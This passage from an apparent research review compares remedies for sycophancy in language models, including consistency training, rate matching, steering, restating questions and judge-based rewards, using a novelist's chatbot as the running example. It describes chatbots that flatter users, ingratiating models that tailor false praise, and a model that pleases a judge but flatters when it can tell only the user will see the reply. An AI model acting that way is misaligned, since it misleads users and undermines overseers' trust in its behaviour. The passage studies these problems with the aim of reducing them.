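| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The Gemma models improved by roughly 10 to 15 points, and accuracy on a general knowledge test never changed by more than 2.5 points. Gemini had less room to improve. The researchers ran it with reasoning switched off, so its result is weak evidence about reasoning models.

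In the training examples, the user always preferred a wrong answer, so the target reply seldom matched the user's choice. A model could have learned to avoid whatever answer the user preferred. The sycophancy tests also used wrong suggestions, so they could not show whether this had happened. Irpan and colleagues warn that models may learn to ignore too much.

Both methods suit sycophancy that is a reflex triggered by the user's stated opinion. When the sycophancy comes from misreading the user, they should help only if the model mistook the stated opinion for a request for reassurance.

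### Opinions the user never states

Suppose the developer trains the novelist's chatbot until adding "I love these chapters" no longer changes its verdict, so it passes a test that adds and removes that sentence. This training doesn't remove any tendency to seek approval. A chatbot with that tendency can still infer what the writer hopes to hear, because the message mentions years of work and asks whether the book is ready.

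A reflexive chatbot that reacts to "my novel" would also pass the same test and keep praising the book, so this failure isn't unique to ingratiation. Training the chatbot to disregard "my novel" as well should fix the reflex, but an ingratiating chatbot could still use any other sign of the writer's hopes.

Wei and colleagues provide some evidence that training on stated opinions carries over only partly to other prompts. After the training, their models matched the user's view only 4.7% to 10.0% less often on questions about politics, philosophy and language research that have no correct answer. This was a far smaller change than the larger models showed on the false sums. Some of these prompts give the user's politics, and the model must infer which answer the user would like. But the questions also have no right answer for the model to fall back on, which alone could explain the smaller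 effect.

Before the training, larger models were more sycophantic on these questions. In the PaLM models, sycophancy rose by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at identifying the answer that fits a user's opinion. If that is right, training on stated opinions will leave more sycophancy in place as models get better at inferring users' opinions.

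A model can also learn to give consistent replies while it still processes the user's opinion. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same replies with and without a user's opinion in the prompt, its activations for the two prompts moved further apart. Training on the activations kept them close together, but only for opinions the researchers had thought to insert.

Developers can't easily delete the evidence of a user's wishes either. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, point out that this information may run through a whole message. Their method compares how often a model does something across several prompts, none of which has to be neutral. Each reply earns the reward

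$$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p)$$

where $T$ is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, $p$ is the share of replies to that prompt that show it, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the target share. Suppose a chatbot calls a weak draft ready in 40% of its replies to a hopeful writer and 5% of its replies to a neutral request. A reply that calls the draft ready earns −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and one that doesn't earns −0.35 × (−0.40) = 0.14. Once the two rates match, neither reply earns anything.

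A developer could submit the same chapters as if from hopeful, indifferent and gloomy writers, and train the chatbot until it gave all of them favourable verdicts at the same rate. This might reduce deliberate ingratiation as well as reflexive sycophancy, because the reward depends on the verdict and not on how the chatbot reached it. But a chatbot that praised every writer equally would also pass, so the target rate has to be based on accurate verdicts.

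Imran and colleagues tested their method only on multiple-choice questions with planted cues. They trained two models to ignore another person's argument for a wrong answer, then tested them on five other cues, such as a suggested answer. Rate matching and ordinary consistency training worked equally well on these cues with Llama 3.1 8B, but only rate matching helped on average with GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. Even without a cue, the models answered fewer than one in five of the test questions correctly, so some of their answer changes were probably due to chance.

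### Restating the user's claim

Developers can also change the message before the model answers it. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (*Ask Don't Tell*, 2026) wrote 40 debatable questions, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta. They turned each into ten assertions that affirmed or denied the claim with varying confidence, some in the first person ("I believe") and some in the third ("the user believes"). GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied, and two of these models scored the replies for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

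Replies to questions scored near zero for sycophancy, while replies to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher. Some of this gap is unavoidable because a bare question contains no opinion to agree with. More confident assertions led to more sycophancy, whereas Islam and colleagues found that flat statements swayed models most. Their questions had correct answers, which may explain the difference.

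The researchers then tried turning assertions into questions. The table gives their estimates on a statistical scale where lower means less sycophantic and zero has no special meaning.

| Treatment of the assertion | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| The model answers it directly | 1.13 |
| An instruction tells the model not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The model rewrites it as a question, then answers | 0.16 |
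| A second model rewrites it, and the first sees only the question | −0.55 |

When a model rewrote the user's assertion itself, the original stayed in the conversation, so the model could still infer what the user hoped to hear. Sycophancy still fell considerably, which suggests that the form of the assertion had caused much of it. It fell further when the answering model never saw the assertion. These results can be explained without assuming that the model inferred the user's wishes, although the UK AI Security Institute's summary of *Ask Don't Tell* describes sycophancy as chatbots saying what they infer users want to hear.

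Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" had a much smaller effect, from 1.42 to 1.19, and did less than the plain instruction. It is uncertain why third-person wording helps at all. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), a study of models that simulate survey respondents, offers three explanations, but the experiments do not favour any of them. The model may no longer seem to be under evaluation, it may no longer be giving its own opinion to a user it could agree with, or it may switch from playing a person to predicting how people answer.

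The novelist already asks a question, so rewriting the message as one would achieve little. The dilemmas that Jain, Park and colleagues used also ended in a question, yet models often took the user's side. A second model could instead reduce the novelist's message to "Are these chapters ready for agents?" That would remove the cue that triggers the reflexive chatbot's sycophancy and most of the information the ingratiating chatbot has about the writer. But an ingratiating chatbot could still infer that whoever asks such a question hopes for a yes.

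Another approach keeps the original message but has the model consider what it would answer if the user had assumed the opposite. *SWAY* (2026) reports that this brought sycophancy close to zero in most models and left them responsive to real evidence. A plain instruction not to be sycophantic had no effect on some models and made others worse. Even the more elaborate method made Claude Haiku overcorrect on some questions by leaning against the user's assumption.

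### Correcting what the model infers

When a model is sycophantic because it misreads the user, the most direct remedy is to correct its picture of the user. A developer could tell the chatbot that people who ask an AI system about their work usually expect an assessment, or steer its activations toward that assumption. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, such steering made replies less comforting but had much less effect on whether they questioned the user's premises. Cheng and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models assumed by default that the user was a reliable source, and prompting them to rely less on that assumption reduced sycophancy.

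Developers have to know what users want, and what users say they want isn't a complete guide. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. But in the paper's own experiments, people gave lower ratings to an assistant instructed to put accuracy first.

The chatbot could avoid relying on an average by asking whether the writer wants encouragement to keep going or help deciding whether to contact agents. If the writer wanted help deciding, the misreading chatbot would have no reason to comfort them with false praise. A reflexive chatbot might ask the question and still call the book gripping, because the words that trigger its praise would still be in the conversation.

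Asking users what they want tells an ingratiating chatbot how to please them. It would be frank with a writer who asked for frankness, so the remedy would appear to have worked. But it would tell a writer who asked for encouragement that the draft was ready, even if it wasn't. A tactful chatbot would find something truthful to encourage, such as the achievement of finishing a novel, without changing its verdict on the draft. Asking therefore corrects a chatbot's mistakes about what users want, but not its willingness to mislead them to satisfy their wishes.

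A chatbot could also show users what it has inferred about them and let them change it. The novelist might see a high score for "wants reassurance" and a low one for "wants criticism", and swap the two. In 2024, a team led by Yida Chen designed a dashboard meant to make conversational AI more transparent and give users more control. Cheng and colleagues note that research on what models infer about users has focused almost entirely on demographics, such as age and gender, so showing users what the model thinks they hope to hear would be a further step.

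Such a display would help only if the scores it showed affected the replies. Cheng and colleagues found only a loose connection between the assumptions a model states and the internal directions that change its behaviour, so a user might correct a score that has no effect on the replies. A developer could check this by changing the score and seeing whether the verdict changes. An accurate display would also let a user see that the chatbot had classed them as someone who needs constant praise, even if it couldn't show whether the chatbot meant to exploit this.

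### Agreement that the user deserves

A remedy can reduce sycophancy by making a model disagree more with everybody, and a test that uses only false claims will miss this. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) therefore had a simulated user take both sides of each topic in separate conversations. A model that agrees both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats is probably just agreeing with the user, whereas one that agrees that the Earth is round but not that it is flat is getting the facts right.

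Buchan steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct away from agreement, using the difference between its average activations when it disagreed with a user and when it agreed. On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, agreement fell by 89% from a starting level of 93%. But the steering also made the model less willing to affirm correct factual statements, including that vaccines do not cause autism. Agreement with correct statements fell by 14% on one measure and 20% on another.

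Steering did more damage when there was hardly any sycophancy to remove. The main experiment asked the model to respond as a friend in a casual conversation. With a neutral prompt instead, the model agreed with only 5% of the claims on the topics where it had previously been sycophantic. Steering at half the strength then cut its agreement with correct facts from 100% to 70%. With the friendly prompt, the same steering cut that agreement by only 3%.

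The model's activations distinguished sycophantic agreement from agreement with facts, but the steering direction overlapped about equally with both. Vennemeyer and colleagues had more success with a direction built specifically from agreement with false claims. Steering with it hardly affected agreement with true ones. Buchan's direction may have been too broad because it came from comparing agreement in general with disagreement in general. The results also come from one small model. On Mistral-7B, the steering reduced sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little for a useful comparison.

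The same two-sided approach would improve tests of other remedies. Testers should give the novelist's chatbot a strong manuscript as well as the weak one. If it now tells both writers that they aren't ready, the remedy has replaced flattery with harshness. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that remedies should preserve a model's ability to update its answers. If a user points out a real mistake in the chatbot's reading of chapter two, the chatbot should change its answer.

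### Keeping tact while fixing the verdict

A more drastic remedy would be to stop the model from forming any picture of its users. This would remove the information an ingratiating chatbot needs to tailor its flattery, but the tactful chatbot needs the same information to deliver an honest verdict kindly.

Explanations also depend on knowing the reader. A frightened patient and a pathologist may ask about the same biopsy result, and a chatbot that can't tell them apart will probably confuse the patient or waste the pathologist's time. Yan and colleagues found that assistants instructed to encourage users' independence also talked more about what users thought and felt, so attention to a user's state of mind is not a fault in itself.

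It makes more sense to keep the verdict the same for every user and let the delivery vary. Consistency training on whole replies is badly suited to this because it would train the chatbot to give a nervous novelist and an experienced editor the same wording. Rate matching could do better if its reward counted only whether the chatbot called the draft ready. Measurements of sycophancy also have to separate the verdict from the delivery. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in longer conversations, is designed not to penalise empathy.

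### Taking approval out of the reward

If a model aims to please the user, a remedy has to change the reward for doing so. Experiments by Naveed and Fain show why user ratings are a risky reward. They compared an ordinary version of GPT-5.4 mini with three versions whose instructions ranged from putting accuracy first to strong flattery. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most flattering one.

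People then talked to one version each. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions, and in the other, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. They rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. The flattering versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions. Training on these ratings would therefore favour the ordinary assistant over the accuracy-first one, but wouldn't necessarily make it increasingly flattering.

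The ratings also mix the content of the reply with its tone. The accuracy-first version had instructions to stay respectful, but people still found it less respectful. A developer who dropped user ratings could lose useful information about when the chatbot sounds cold.

One way to separate the two is to have a judge score the verdict without seeing the user's opinion. For the novel, this judge would see the chapters and the chatbot's assessment but not the writer's message. A second judge could read the whole exchange and rate only its clarity and tact. Because the first judge wouldn't know what the writer hoped for, the chatbot could not raise the verdict's score on average by fitting it to those hopes. It would score best by giving the verdict that the first judge thought the chapters deserved.

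This arrangement has weaknesses. The assessment might reveal what the writer wanted, for instance by saying that all those years have paid off. The judge might like enthusiastic reviews, and then training would teach the chatbot to praise everyone. Hiding the message would also hide legitimate requests, such as to comment only on the dialogue. A developer could pass these requests on in neutral words, but this would bring back some of the difficulty of restating a claim.

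A chatbot that already sought approval might learn to please the judge instead of ceasing to seek approval. Its verdicts would be sound as long as the judge's standards were, but it might return to flattery when it could tell that only the user would see the reply. Reading the reasoning trace could help detect this only while the trace reflected the model's real reasons, and training that penalizes what appears in the trace can make it reflect those reasons less accurately.

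Developers can also reward independence directly. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, split the reward into separate parts for resisting pressure, staying faithful to the supplied context, keeping a consistent position, suppressing agreement and being factually correct. Across five models, this training reduced sycophancy on every measure they used. It also reduced agreement with suggested answers on another benchmark by up to 17 points, though the training had not included that kind of pressure. When they removed parts of the reward, they found that each governed a separate aspect of the behaviour.

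That is good evidence that a change to the reward can carry over to new cues. It doesn't show whether the models had stopped aiming for approval, since a model without that aim could also learn to resist pressure more broadly.

### Users who are easy to please

Developers can check whether a remedy works on selective flattery by comparing the replies that different users receive. Williams and colleagues found that standard sycophancy scores can miss harmful replies that only a small minority of users receive. If 2% of conversations involved such users, a random sample of 1,000 would include only about 20 of those conversations. A test for selective flattery should therefore include equal numbers of easily pleased and hard-to-please users and report their results separately.

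A test could present the same weak chapters as the work of two writers, one who thanks the chatbot for every compliment and one who says that compliments from software mean nothing. If the chatbot tells only the first writer that the draft is ready, its verdict depends on which writer is easier to please. *SyPS* (2026) similarly presents the same situation with a neutral request and with requests for validation, such as "I really need you to tell me that I am not the asshole here", and measures how sycophancy changes.

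However, a request for validation is itself a cue, so a difference doesn't prove ingratiation. Developers should keep some signs that a user is easily pleased out of any corrective training and use them only in tests, to see whether the training has removed the selectivity or only the model's response to a few cues.

### The case for a single remedy

On a rival view, developers don't need to sort sycophancy into kinds. If approval training produced the habit, the misreading and the wish to please, a better reward might treat all three. The analysis by Shapira and colleagues supports this up to a point. In their equation, the change in a response's probability depends on the reward it earns and how strongly training optimizes for that reward, not on the reason for the response. OpenAI was also able to deal with the GPT-4o update by withdrawing it, without first determining why the model flattered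 people.

In the earlier example, a model that originally praised weak drafts half the time rose to 73% when praise earned 0.2 more reward than candour and $\beta$ was 5. Removing that advantage would leave the rate at 50%, because training would no longer favour either reply. If candour earned 0.2 more than praise, the rate would fall to 27%, and if it earned 0.6 more, the rate would fall to about 5%. Taking approval out of the reward therefore stops the amplification, but removing the original flattery requires a reward that favours candour.

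Some sycophancy probably existed before fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues found that most of the attention heads that carry a user's opinion already did so in the base model, and Cheng and colleagues trace misreading to training on human conversation. These findings are consistent with the rival view, since rewarding accurate verdicts would also correct such errors, whatever their origin.

More seriously, a reward can correct only what the judges notice. Suppose the judges give candour an advantage of 0.6 with most writers but miss the chatbot's flattery of the 2% who are easily pleased, for whom praise keeps its old advantage of 0.2. The chatbot would then praise about 5% of weak drafts from most writers and 73% from the easily pleased group. Its overall rate would be only about 6%, which would hide the problem. The filters that Williams and colleagues tried had a similar weakness, because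 some of the model's manipulation survived in subtler forms.

The rival view is therefore strongest as advice about where to start. A developer who can train the model should first reward accurate verdicts over pleasing ones, since this could help with all three kinds of sycophancy. The differences between the kinds matter more when deciding how to test the result. Removing known cues is a fair test for a reflex, but if the model may be seeking approval, the developer should also test it with unfamiliar signs of what users want and with users who are easy to please. Those tests would be worthwhile even if the model had no such aim, because a sufficiently detailed reflex could cause the same harm.

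Step 5 is therefore only partly supported. The effect of telling a model more about what its users want does depend on the model's aim. It should help a chatbot that misreads its users, but it could help an ingratiating one flatter them more effectively. Most other remedies depend on reaching all the information that shapes the verdict, and they can miss some of it whether or not the model has an aim.

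### Remedies and kinds compared

In the table, "experiment" means researchers observed the remedy's effect on the sort of behaviour that each kind of sycophancy would produce. It doesn't mean they established which kind was present. "Argument" means the effect is a prediction based on how the remedy works.

| Remedy | Reflexive agreement | Misreading | Ingratiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on irrelevant opinions | Reduces it for stated opinions (experiment) | Helps if a stated opinion caused the mistake (argument) | Leaves other signs of the user's wishes (argument) |
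| Consistency training | Reduces it for stated preferences (experiment) | Helps if the training covers the misleading signs (argument) | Leaves signs outside the training (argument) |
| Restating a claim as a question | Reduces it (experiment) | Removes some misleading evidence (argument) | Helps only if the wish becomes hard to guess (argument) |
| Correcting assumptions about the user | Little effect if no inference is involved (argument) | Makes replies less comforting, with less effect on accepted premises (experiment) | May improve the flattery (argument) |
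| Asking users, or showing them the model's picture of them | Little effect while the cue remains (argument) | Corrects mistakes about what they want (argument) | Helps only if they want frankness (argument) |
| Steering against agreement in general | Reduces it, along with some deserved agreement (experiment) | May reduce false reassurance (argument) | May reduce agreement but leaves the aim (argument) |
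| Rewarding independence and accuracy | Reduces it, including for some new cues (experiment) | Helps if judges mark down false reassurance (argument) | Reduces the gain from flattery that judges notice (argument) |
| Judging verdicts without the user's opinion | Helps if the judge marks down undeserved praise (argument) | Favours the deserved verdict over a comforting one (argument) | Removes the gain from fitting the verdict to the user (argument) |
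| Comparing easily pleased users with others | Reveals reflexes that depend on the kind of user (argument) | Reveals mistakes about particular users (argument) | Reveals selective flattery but doesn't correct it (argument) |
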